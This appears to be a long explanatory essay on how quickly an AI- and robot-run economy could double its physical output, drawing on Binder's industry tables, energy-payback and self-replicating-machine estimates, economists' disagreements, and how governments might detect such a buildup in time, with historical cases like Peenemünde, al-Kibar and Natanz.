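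To replace the workers, Binder added two industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. He assumed that a robot body costs $30,000 and, because it works around the clock, does the work of about four people. He also assumed that a server with eight processors can do the thinking of about 130 people and costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match a human brain. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so Binder also tried costs ten times as high.

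| How plants run | Growth rate if labour is free | Growth rate with robots and computing | Doubling time | Doubling time at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 15 months | 25 months |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 12 months | 20 months |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 18 months |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 6.6 months | 12 months |

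Binder calls the third row emergency utilisation because factories run this way in wartime, and he expects robot factories to do at least as well. At the rate of 0.79 a year, output grows 2.2-fold in twelve months. The cost of robots and computing matters less than one might expect because these two new industries supply only about 2% of output. In the fastest-growing mix, which is mostly heavy industry, construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

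A much cruder calculation gives nearly the same answer. The capital that Binder counts, including roads and other public infrastructure, was worth about $34 trillion in 2017, and American GDP was about $19.5 trillion. A country that could turn all its output into new capital would add 57% to its stock in a year, or a little over half after replacing what had worn out. That is close to the 0.56 in the table's first row. The result therefore depends mainly on whether robots can do all the work and whether people who now produce haircuts and insurance policies could produce machine tools instead, and little on the details of 398 industries.

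Davidson and Hadshar had reached a similar figure in 2025. Their two estimates of how long automated factories using existing technology would take to double both came to about a year. Binder also ran a coarser version of his calculation for 18 rich countries and found similar rates.

### How delays slow compounding

So far every new plant has started work as soon as its parts were ready. A construction lag slows growth because plants under construction can't yet help to build others. If each unit of capital *K* produces *a* units of new capital a year, and these take a time *τ* to become usable, then

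$$\frac{dK}{dt} = a\,K(t-\tau)$$

For steady growth, *K* must rise in proportion to *e*^(λ*t*). Putting that into the equation gives

$$\lambda = a\,e^{-\lambda\tau}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda\tau\, e^{\lambda\tau} = a\tau$$

Mathematicians write *W*(*z*) for the number *w* that satisfies *we*^*w* = *z*, and call *W* the Lambert function. The growth rate is therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{W(a\tau)}{\tau}$$

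With *a* = 1 and a lag of half a year, the growth rate λ is 0.70, which is 30% lower than it would be without the lag. If better technology makes each plant a thousand times as productive, so that *a* = 1,000, λ rises only to about 9.3, or 13 times its earlier value.

| Output of new capital per unit of capital per year (*a*) | Doubling time without a lag | With a one-month lag | With a six-month lag |
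|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 42 days | 95 days |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 13 days | 44 days |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 6.5 days | 27 days |

When *aτ* is well below 1, λ is close to *a* and the lag hardly matters, as in an economy whose plants take years to produce their own value in new plants but only months to build. When *aτ* is far above 1, λ is roughly ln(*aτ*)/*τ*, so further gains in productivity add very little, while halving the lag nearly doubles the growth rate. In the table, a tenfold gain in productivity with a one-month lag gives slightly faster growth than a hundredfold gain with a six-month lag.

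An economy can double in 27 days, even though each plant takes six months to build, by starting very many plants at once. At *a* = 1,000, about 106 plants are under construction for every finished one, compared with fewer than one for every two at *a* = 1. Under Amdahl's law, a single project has a fixed minimum duration. Growth has no such limit, but each further gain is harder to achieve.

With present technology, lags between spending on equipment or buildings and using them matter little to the American economy's growth. Builders pay for materials as they go, so a factory that takes six months to build ties up the average dollar for about three. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an average lag of five weeks for equipment and six months for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66 per year. A lag of two years for buildings, which corresponds to about four years of construction,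 lowers it to 0.48, at which the economy would still double in 17 months.

Poorer ores and costlier energy also slow growth. Binder expects ore to have only a small effect, because an automated economy would depend mostly on iron, which is plentiful. Oil is a bigger problem, since building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. With nuclear power at the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate would be 0.50, and with solar panels and four hours of battery storage it would be 0.45. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply.

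The next table adds the deductions one after another.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, emergency utilisation | Doubling time, every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 9.8 months | 6.0 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 10.5 months | 6.6 months |
| Costlier ore and energy | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Construction lags | 14 months | 8.8 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

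The last row, which comes from a standard economic model of how much people save, is the least certain. A government that feared a rival was reinvesting everything might hold consumption down for years. Without such pressure, people who were suddenly much richer might want to consume more.

### Starting from today's economy

An economy can grow at its von Neumann rate only if it has the right mix of industries. If the two-plant economy starts with 90 mills and only 10 shops, the shops can at first equip just 15 new plants a year. A planner who wanted to grow quickly would therefore make every new plant a shop until there were two shops per mill, which takes 1.9 years. Steelmaking capacity doesn't grow during that time. It first doubles 2.6 years from the start, then doubles every eight months.

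The American economy would need a similar adjustment, because it has few factories that make machine tools. To model the change, Binder used a simpler table of 71 industries. In his model, a planner puts all output beyond what people already consume wherever it speeds up growth most. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, much as American output of tanks and fighters did in the Second World War. Electricity takes longest to double, because power stations need a lot of capital and the country already has so many of them. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs it.

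Energy production doubles in 2.4 years without construction lags and in about four years with realistic ones. Binder expects the next doubling to take only about two more years. The table shows how the doubling time depends on lags and on how much output the country is willing to reinvest.

| Largest share of output reinvested | Lag | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
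| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Six months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

Lags slow the first doubling more than they slow steady growth. In the second row, a six-month lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, because the planner has to build machine tools first, then the factories that make turbines and transformers, and then the power stations.

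The four years start once AI and robots can do all the work. Investors may take time to believe they can, and the first automated builders will make mistakes. On the other hand, Binder starts from the economy of 2017, and by the time such AI exists, companies may have spent years building data centres, power stations and robot factories.

Binder also asks how much the result depends on the size of the initial investment. Suppose the automated sector reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share *f* of the ordinary economy's output *Y* each year. Its capital then follows

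$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \lambda K + fY$$

If *f* is 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If *f* is 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only seven years because the automated sector soon grows mostly from its own output. By this calculation, a single rich company could start the process. But in the equation, even a tiny automated sector can grow at the full rate, which would be difficult in practice. The company would have to keep buying chips, alloys and specialised machines until it was large enough to make them itself, and its suppliers or a government could cut it off.

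### Cheaper factories and older methods

American factories in 2017 suited human workers who earned American wages. Binder therefore looked for production methods that would suit robots better, considering only those that companies use now or have used. With these methods, he estimates a von Neumann rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which gives a doubling time of four to eight months.

He is most confident about the gain from leaving out what only people need. An automated mining company doesn't need offices, canteens, a payroll department or trucks with cabs. Removing these raises the growth rate to 0.88, after accounting for construction lags, which very capable AI has shortened.

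Three further changes would raise the growth rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year, so the economy would double in about six months. AI could manage every plant more like the best ones, though this would add only a little. It could use more labour and less machinery, since robot labour would cost about 8% of present wages. It could also build things to wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when investments return 5% a year, but if the economy doubles every year, the machine will be a negligible part of the total for almost all of its life, so a cheaper one that lasts five years would be a better investment.

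The largest gain would come from robots going back to older production methods. American companies have spent seventy years replacing workers with machines, so they now use much more capital to make each tonne of steel or aluminium. That made sense when wages were rising, but it more than halved the rate at which the economy's capital could reproduce itself if labour were free. Binder let a computer choose among production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that have changed little enough to compare. Together with the other improvements, this raised the growth rate to between 1.69 and 1.84, or a doubling time of less than five months.

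This range is less well supported than the estimate of about a year. Binder relied on the AI model Claude for engineering estimates of how much lighter and cheaper each kind of equipment could be, and those estimates weren't based on measurements. He also didn't recalculate how quickly the new mix of methods would deplete resources. The range also leaves out consumption, and if people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be roughly twice as long.

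### What the tables leave out

The tables describe an economy where almost nothing goes wrong, with no export restrictions, court orders stopping mines, or wars interrupting shipping. To calculate the von Neumann rate, Binder assumes that the country makes everything itself by American methods, including goods it now imports. That avoids the question of trade barriers, but knowing the average cost of an industry's equipment isn't enough for a country to create an industry it lacks.

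Binder also assumes that machines can do every job. Today's machines can't, and they are expensive. In the robot tests described earlier, the computing alone cost more than $200 an hour, far above even Binder's case of tenfold costs. Binder argues that a few jobs that only people can do would matter fairly little. If people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take over that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is Amdahl's ceiling for a process that is 95% automatic. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach it in a little over four years. But this assumes that the freed workers, such as accountants, can learn the remaining jobs, which might be the most skilled ones in the factory.

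Demand could also run out if the economy kept doubling, a concern one reader raised. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for three or four doublings. Beyond that, growth would need new kinds of goods or a different motive. Another reader suggested an arms race, which has no natural limit.

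The most specific objection concerns computer chips. A commenter on the first essay thought that doubling the output of leading-edge chips every year with current technology might be very hard, and that this was plausibly the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. The commenter answered that this depended on whether money could expand such a complicated industry that much. Binder admitted that he hadn't studied this in detail and that a shortage might be hidden inside one of his broader industry categories.

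His reply works better for steady growth than for the first few years. An economy that grows at 0.7 a year and needs three years to bring a fab into full production must have about eight fabs finished or under way for every one it would need with no delay. It can do that if chips are a small part of the economy. But a fab started today would not produce chips next year, however much was spent on it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also identifies chip production as probably the slowest link in the loop by which AI improves AI.

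Whether chip supply would hold up the robots depends on how much computing each one needs. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) estimate that the Nvidia processors in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million human-level minds, if software were as efficient as Carlsmith estimates the brain to be. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. Four more years at the same pace would bring it to around 280 million minds, more than enough for the tens of millions of robots that Binder expects by then. If each mind needed a hundred times as much computing, there would be enough for fewer than three million. The chip objection is therefore serious only if AI remains much less efficient than the brain.

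When the writer Vasco Grilo shared Forethought's interview with Binder in September 2026, he commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, because the tables show only how fast the economy could grow if people built it for growth and let robots do the work, not whether people will do so.

### Why economists disagree

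The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on the economy comes from Daron Acemoglu. He started with the tasks that AI could help with at the time, which made up about a fifth of American work by wages. He expected companies to find automation worthwhile for less than a quarter of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Multiplying that share by the typical cost saving on each task gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, and a slightly larger gain in GDP.

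Acemoglu's calculation leaves out full automation, so it doesn't conflict with Binder's. Binder objects that it essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. He notes that by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, so the list of tasks is already out of date. But Acemoglu may still be right that companies adopt new technology slowly.

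Trammell and Korinek ask what standard growth theory predicts if machines do become good substitutes for workers. In the simplest case, output is

$$Y = AK + BL$$

where *K* is machines, *L* is human workers, and *B* is how much each worker produces. *A* then has a concrete meaning: it is how many machines a machine can build in a year, much like *a* in the lag equation. Even if *A* never improves, the machines multiply exponentially. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions. Automating only research has less certain effects, partly because some experiments may have to follow one another. They don't estimate how likely any of this is.

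They also examine what happens if some input, such as land, can't grow. If land accounts for 5% of output, the long-run growth rate becomes 20 times the rate at which technology improves, compared with about 1.5 times today. With technology improving by 1% a year, the economy would grow by about 20% a year, well short of doubling. Growth would take a long time to slow that far, however, because in their formula output per machine falls with only the 0.05th power of the number of machines. After ten doublings, it is still at 71% of its original level. Land would be a much tighter limit if other inputs couldn't easily replace it, but they consider such a tight limit unlikely in the foreseeable future.

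Their review also helps explain how Jones's weak links could be consistent with Binder's tables. Machines can multiply rapidly as long as they can replace people in making machines, even if haircuts, teaching and nursing still need people, so the weak links that could stop an industrial explosion are the ones in mines, factories and building sites. Consumption might grow slowly while the output of steel, robots and weapons grew rapidly. GDP might not show the full change, because the goods that became plentiful would also become cheap. Binder therefore measures physical output, which better reflects material capability.

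Of the economic studies, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, come closest to weighing the likelihood. They define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, a doubling time of about two and a half years, and they go through three arguments for it and nine against. In one of their models, growth passes that threshold if the cost of the hardware that replaces one worker is at most

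$$\$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. At their estimate of $15,000 per worker, investing a fifth of output is enough, and many countries have done that. At $150,000, the economy would have to invest everything. They also tested what happens if investment takes several years to have its full effect, and found only a slightly lower growth rate. Even so, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at only about even by the end of the century. They warn against high confidence, because the models describe conditions far outside anything that economists have observed.

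Forecasts from other models also vary widely. The research organisation RAND simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. The default run of GATE, a model from Epoch AI, had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, compared with the usual rate of around 3% a year. That result astonished the economists who host *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*. Much of this spread comes from different assumptions about how soon AI will be able to do most work and how quickly companies will adopt it.

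Governments might also decide against rapid automation. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but generally only if countries coordinated for a long time and controlled a great many companies and people. Binder doubts that such a ban would hold, because any country that broke it would be vastly richer within a few years. Nuclear power is a partial comparison, since Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while China kept building new ones.

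## How fast could physical production grow with much better technology?

A typical solar panel has to run for about a year before it has returned the energy that went into making it. That year is its *energy payback time*, and it limits how fast an economy powered by such panels can grow. Suppose a better panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, so its payback time *T* is ten days. Even if all its output goes into making more panels, and everything else is free, the stock can grow by only a tenth a day. In general, the growth rate λ obeys

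$$\lambda \leq \frac{1}{T}$$

The shortest possible doubling time is therefore 0.69*T*, or about seven days in this case. It is shorter than the payback time because new panels start producing energy before the old ones have generated as much as it took to make them.

In Binder's model, an automated economy could double in four to eight months with methods that companies have already used, and energy is the slowest part to expand. In the fourth essay of his series, from June 2026, he calculates how short the payback time could become with better technology.

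### A solar farm built to last one year

Better metallurgy would save little of this energy. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy chemically required to turn ore into metal, a ratio that has barely changed in decades. Binder therefore saves energy mainly by using less material. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive 25 years outdoors. Fast growth favours cheap, short-lived equipment, so he designs everything to last one year.

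His panel is a plastic film that a machine unrolls on the ground and staples down, like the sheeting farmers lay around crops. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that half a micrometre per layer is enough. A square metre of film takes 4.08 megajoules to make. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, counting the nights. The film converts a quarter of that, and dust, heat and wiring cost it a fifth of the result, which leaves 40 watts. The payback time of the film alone is

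$$\frac{4{,}080{,}000\ \text{joules}}{40\ \text{watts}} = 102{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 1.2\ \text{days}$$

Factories also need power at night and are often far from the sunniest land. Binder adds iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust, and aluminium lines that carry the power 1,000 kilometres. The complete system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. Nearly two thirds of that energy goes into cables, converters and pylons, and about a sixth into panels. Without the batteries, it would take 12.3 days, because a line that carries all its power around noon needs much more aluminium than one that runs steadily.

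The factories that make all this take energy to build too. In Binder's design, an aluminium smelting cell takes as much energy to build as goes into 16 days' worth of its metal. Over a working life of many years that would be negligible. But in an economy growing at a rate λ, the average machine is only 1/λ old, so it has had little time to repay its cost. Binder adds up 36 processes and finds a payback time, in days, of

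$$T = 10.4 + 154\lambda$$

The growth rate λ can't exceed 1/*T*, so its maximum is the positive solution of 154λ² + 10.4λ = 1. That is 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

Binder designed the system with help from the AI model Claude, which also estimated the size and construction time of each factory. As a check, he replaced the lean factories with ones that use as much capital as today's, which raised the 13 days to 32. Errors in the factory estimates could therefore easily double the result, but probably not turn weeks into years. The components are a bigger uncertainty. Solar cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them on a large scale, and one catalyst in the batteries has worked for only hundreds of hours. Binder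 also assumes plenty of robot labour.

Growth at this pace could not last long. A system of 18 terawatts, roughly the power the world uses now, would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the perovskite contains, after only two or three doublings. Seawater holds more iodine, and other cell designs might avoid caesium. But after about eight doublings, which would take between four and five months at 16 days each, the panels would cover all the land on Earth.

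The 16-day limit also accounts only for energy. In Binder's tables, making energy free while keeping present methods for everything else raises the economy's growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then become the slowest parts. At that rate the economy still takes five and a half months to double. To approach 16 days, engineers would have to redesign those industries as drastically as the solar farm. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, whose long supply chains are hard to analyse from basic physics. Even if a wafer took only 30 days to make, as he assumes for very capable AI, an economy that doubled every 16 days would have to start nearly four wafers for each one it finished.

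### Waiting for the truck and the sunrise

A delay slows a system's growth more when the system takes less time to generate the energy used to build it, as the lag equation in the previous section predicts. The table shows this for several versions of Binder's solar power system, without the factories. The lag is the average time between putting energy into a part and getting power from it.

| Solar system | Energy payback | Average lag | Doubling time without lag | With lag |
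|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and 1,000 km of lines | 10.4 days | 2.4 days | 7.2 days | 8.7 days |
| Storage, power used on site | 4.3 days | 2.7 days | 3.0 days | 4.7 days |
| No storage, power used on site | 1.7 days | 1.8 days | 1.2 days | 2.3 days |
| The same, with materials made at the chemical minimum of energy | 0.4 days | 1.4 days | 7 hours | 22 hours |

In the last row, the lag triples the doubling time. Much of the lag comes from the cycle of day and night, which faster thinking can't shorten. A field of solar panels that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning.

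These lags apply only if every factory is next to its suppliers. In practice, materials go through two or three stages of transport between the mine and the solar field. If each stage took three days, including loading and waiting, the doubling time in the first row would rise from about 9 days to 12 or 13. The same delays would add only about 2% to the doubling time of panels that take a year to generate the energy used to make them. A planner should therefore move the factories closer together if the panels are very fast, and otherwise improve the panels. With the factories included, Binder finds that all the versions he considers could double within about a month, even with twelve days of delay at every stage.

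### What bacteria, flies and rats can show

Living things already copy themselves faster than this. Some bacteria double in less than an hour, and the fastest algae double every couple of hours using sunlight. Davidson and Hadshar looked at animals with brains, reasoning that a machine able to rebuild an economy must behave in complicated ways. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. From this they estimated that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

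These examples show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but they are weaker evidence about industry. A laboratory fly is like a car plant that receives finished engines, because it eats sugar and yeast, and other organisms have already done much of the chemistry. By contrast, lichens, which often live on bare rock, may grow only a few millimetres a year. Algae make their own food, but they take their raw materials from the water around them. They also can't smelt steel, make chips or send power across a continent, all of which robots would have to do to rebuild an economy.

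Some readers thought Davidson and Hadshar were too cautious. One asked why anyone should expect evolution to have found the fastest possible design, since nobody treats the cheetah as a limit on the speed of machines. Another proposed growing huge numbers of small, fly-like organisms and merging them by metamorphosis into large creatures that could build ordinary mines and factories. Such creatures would not depend on global supply chains, but nobody knows how to make them, and the furnaces they built would still have to warm up slowly.

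### Smaller machines work faster

Flies multiply faster than rats partly because they are smaller, and small machines may have a similar advantage. Suppose an engineer shrinks a milling machine to a fifth of its length, width and height, but its cutter still moves at the same speed. Each stroke is a fifth as long, so it takes a fifth of the time. It removes 1/125 as much metal, but the machine also weighs 1/125 as much. The small machine can therefore cut its own weight in metal five times as quickly.

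Carl Feynman, an engineer, used this argument to design a self-copying machine shop in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). His "Autofac" is a metal shed of about one cubic metre, full of robot arms and machine tools at a fifth of normal size, under the control of an AI in a distant data centre. Feynman estimates, and a professional machinist agreed, that one person would need about a year to build a complete machine shop. He divides that by five for size and by four because the robots never rest, then doubles it because they are clumsy:

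$$\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{4}\times 2 = \frac{1}{10}\ \text{of a year, or about five weeks}$$

He raised the estimate again in a comment on Binder's third essay, where he suggested letting the tiny economy multiply at its best size while a small part of it makes full-sized goods.

Some equipment doesn't work well at a fifth of the size. Feynman notes that electric motors and ovens have to be proportionally larger, and that a small batch of molten steel loses heat too fast. He guesses that a steel mill must melt at least a cubic metre at a time, which is enough for 100 Autofacs.

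Each new Autofac also needs a one-kilogram "starter pack" of electronics, wire, grinding wheels and other parts that it can't make. After three years of doubling every five weeks, there would be about a billion Autofacs, and the ordinary economy would have had to supply a million tonnes of starter packs. One commenter objected that these parts take far more effort to make than their weight suggests. Feynman replied that he had expected the project to take many years, but the objection also applies to the copying time. Autofacs can double every five weeks only if chip factories and other suppliers expand just as fast, so five weeks is an estimate of how quickly metalworking could copy itself if someone else made the hard parts.

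### Machines that place atoms

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the idea of shrinking machine shops down to atoms to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who saw nothing in the laws of physics that would prevent people from moving matter atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler later developed the idea into *molecular manufacturing*, in which tiny machines build products by putting molecules exactly where they should go. In a passage quoted in the book, Drexler imagines a replicator made of a billion atoms. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours of doubling, there would be 69 billion replicators, weighing about a milligram in total.

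The replicator would be this fast mostly because it is so small. Researchers can already move single atoms with the extremely sharp tip of a scanning probe microscope. If such a microscope weighed two kilograms and placed ten carbon atoms a second, it would need about 300 million billion years to place its own weight in atoms. Drexler's replicator would be around 200 nanometres across, half a million times smaller than a microscope 10 centimetres across. By the scaling argument, it could place five million atoms a second, so his figure of one million is reasonable.

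Whether such a machine could work is disputed. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers would be too thick and too sticky to handle atoms one by one. Drexler answered that his machines would position reactive molecules and would not need such fingers.

Errors are another problem. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology research, the chance of a critical error in simple self-assembly grows with the number of parts until hardly any products work. To have a 90% chance of placing a billion atoms without a mistake, a machine could misplace only about one atom in ten billion. Cells achieve comparable accuracy when they copy DNA, but only by checking and repairing the copies. A replicator might do the same, or tolerate some errors.

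The Council concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" (quoted in *molecular manufacturing*, 2010). But in *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson judges that little in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, is likely to be very wrong. Both could be right, since a design can obey the laws of physics even if no one knows how well it would run.

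Drexler's replicator also floats in a bottle of ready-made chemicals. If molecular machines had to store solar energy overnight and send it across a country, they would face the same limits on batteries and cables as Binder's solar farm, and Binder expects they would also take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out doubling times of several days.

### Inventing the first copy

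A short doubling time is useful only once there is something to double. If the first working machine weighs *m*, the time needed to reach a total weight *M* is

$$t = t_{\text{invent}} + t_{\text{build}} + t_{\text{double}}\,\log_2\frac{M}{m}$$

Growing from one gram to a million tonnes takes about 40 doublings, which would take 40 days at one doubling a day or 11 hours at Drexler's speed. If it took five years to invent and build the first gram, using the faster machine would shorten the whole project by only about 2%. For a technology that copies itself this quickly, almost all the uncertainty about when it could transform industry is about the time before the first copy.

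Work on placing atoms is at a very early stage. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports using a microscope to put carbon fragments at chosen places on a silicon surface while controlling how they bonded. Until then, researchers had performed single operations of this kind but had not used them to assemble extended structures. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, reports adding carbon atoms to a silicon crystal and removing silicon atoms from it at chosen sites. To copy itself, a replicator would have to perform about a billion such operations in three dimensions, and the copy would have to be able to do the same.

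Human progress so far may be a poor guide to how fast a superintelligence could develop molecular machines. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note suspected that it would need only one laboratory and a few days, which would make most analysis of robot factories irrelevant. Another suggested that molecular machines might be easier to develop than humanoid robots because each attempt would take less time. A first replicator would also need hardly any material, so building it would not require a large factory. But these readers did not describe the steps from today's microscopes to a working replicator, and the Council found that nobody could reliably predict the best route.

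Binder's solar farm is much closer to existing technology, and its builders might not have to spend a year testing whether the film lasts that long. While the system doubles every 16 days, panels that failed after three months would lose only about 2% of their value for growth, because newer panels would vastly outnumber them by then. The battery catalyst would need more testing first. If it failed after three weeks, the loss would be about 40%.

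## Would others see a buildup in time to respond?

Once a solar farm like Binder's covered a square kilometre, anyone could find it in free satellite images. If it doubled every 16 days, it would need almost nine more months to cover 90,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Portugal. Other governments would have those nine months to notice the farm, work out what it was for and respond. *Warning time* is the time between when others notice a buildup and when it becomes usable. Slow physical work can give governments years of warning time, but only if they are watching and able to act.

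### What a large project gives away

Builders start by clearing land, and bare ground is easy to see from above. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation tracks AI data centres, even the free, blurry images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new buildings.

A large plant also needs a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors need about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Nearly all of that power becomes heat. In spring 2025 an environmental group flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis and found at least 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for permits for only 15.

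Unusual orders can expose a project before it is ready. In April 1990 British customs officers seized eight huge steel tubes bound for Iraq. The paperwork described them as petrochemical pipes, but they were sections of a gun barrel meant to be about 150 metres long. Some equipment, such as ASML's lithography machines, has only one seller to watch.

The people who work on a buildup can also reveal it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that setting up and running a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, all of whom investigators could interview. Sometimes a lack of published research is itself evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to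 urge work on a bomb.

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a single system to link traces of a buildup, such as trade records, building permits, requests for grid connections, job advertisements and water use. A new substation or a hundred job advertisements may mean little alone, but they are harder to explain away when they appear at the same address.

### How much warning is enough?

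Suppose a buildup takes *B* months and others notice it after *D* months. They then need *C* months to decide what to do and *R* months to do it. Their response is in time only if

$$B - D > C + R$$

The left-hand side is the warning time. With detection after six months, a decision in six and a response in nine, a two-year buildup leaves a little room, and a nine-month one leaves none:

| Build time | Detection delay | Warning time | Decision and response | Result |
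|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6 months | 18 months | 15 months | 3 months to spare |
| 9 months | 6 months | 3 months | 15 months | 12 months too late |

In the second case, better surveillance alone wouldn't give others enough time to respond. Even if they noticed the nine-month buildup on its first day, their response would come six months too late. xAI built its Memphis data centre in about four months, so on these assumptions the data centre would have been running before anyone noticed it.

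If an automated industry keeps doubling, the warning others get depends on how small it is when they notice it and how quickly it doubles. An industry noticed at 1% of the size that would make it dangerous still has 6.6 doublings to go. That gives more than six and a half years of warning if it doubles every year, and three and a half months if it doubles every 16 days. Noticing it at a tenth of that size, 0.1%, adds more than three years in the first case but only 53 days in the second. If others need 15 months to decide and respond, and they notice the industry at 1%, they would be in time only if it took longer than about 2.3 months to double.

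### What happened when others found out

Governments have faced this problem many times with weapons programmes. The dates below are approximate where the records differ.

| Project | Work began | Others recognised it | What they did | When it was usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peenemünde, Germany (rockets) | 1936 | Spring 1943 | Bombed it in August 1943 | September 1944 |
| Al-Kibar, Syria (reactor) | 2001 | Spring 2007 | Bombed it in September 2007 | Nearly ready when bombed |
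| Natanz, Iran (uranium enrichment) | 2001 | Public from August 2002 | Talks, sanctions, sabotage, bombing in 2025 | 2006 |
| Fordow, Iran (uranium enrichment) | 2006 | Public from September 2009 | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, bombing in 2025 | End of 2011 |
| Missile silos, western China | 2020 | Public from June 2021 | Nothing that stopped them | From about 2022 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | Inspections from 1991 | Years before discovery |

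The German army developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. A British pilot photographed the site by chance in May 1942, but nobody could explain the large earth rings in the pictures. In March 1943, British intelligence secretly recorded two captured German generals talking about rockets, and by June analysts had found the rockets in new photographs. Almost 600 bombers attacked the site in August. That was more than a year before the first V-2 hit London, so by the formula the British responded in time. But the raid was too weak to stop the V-2. By most estimates it delayed the rocket by only about two months, and the Germans moved production into tunnels.

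Syria's reactor at al-Kibar stood in the desert for years before anyone identified it. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for. Early in 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside that left little doubt it was a reactor, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September. The reactor was within weeks or months of starting, and bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material. Detection had taken six years, but Israel still acted barely in time because its leaders decided within months and already had the aircraft they needed.

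Iran's enrichment plants were public knowledge years before they started running. An exiled opposition group revealed Natanz in August 2002, and it began enriching uranium in 2006. In between, European negotiators persuaded Iran to suspend much of the work for a time. Later the Stuxnet computer worm ruined around 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran soon replaced them. Fordow, the second plant, lies deep inside a mountain. According to the American military, officers who began studying it in 2009 realised that the United States had no weapon that could destroy it. The country spent years developing and improving one, and first dropped it on Fordow in June 2025, more than 13 years after enrichment began there. The military response therefore also had to wait for something to be built. The 2015 agreement worked faster and stopped enrichment at Fordow for nearly four years.

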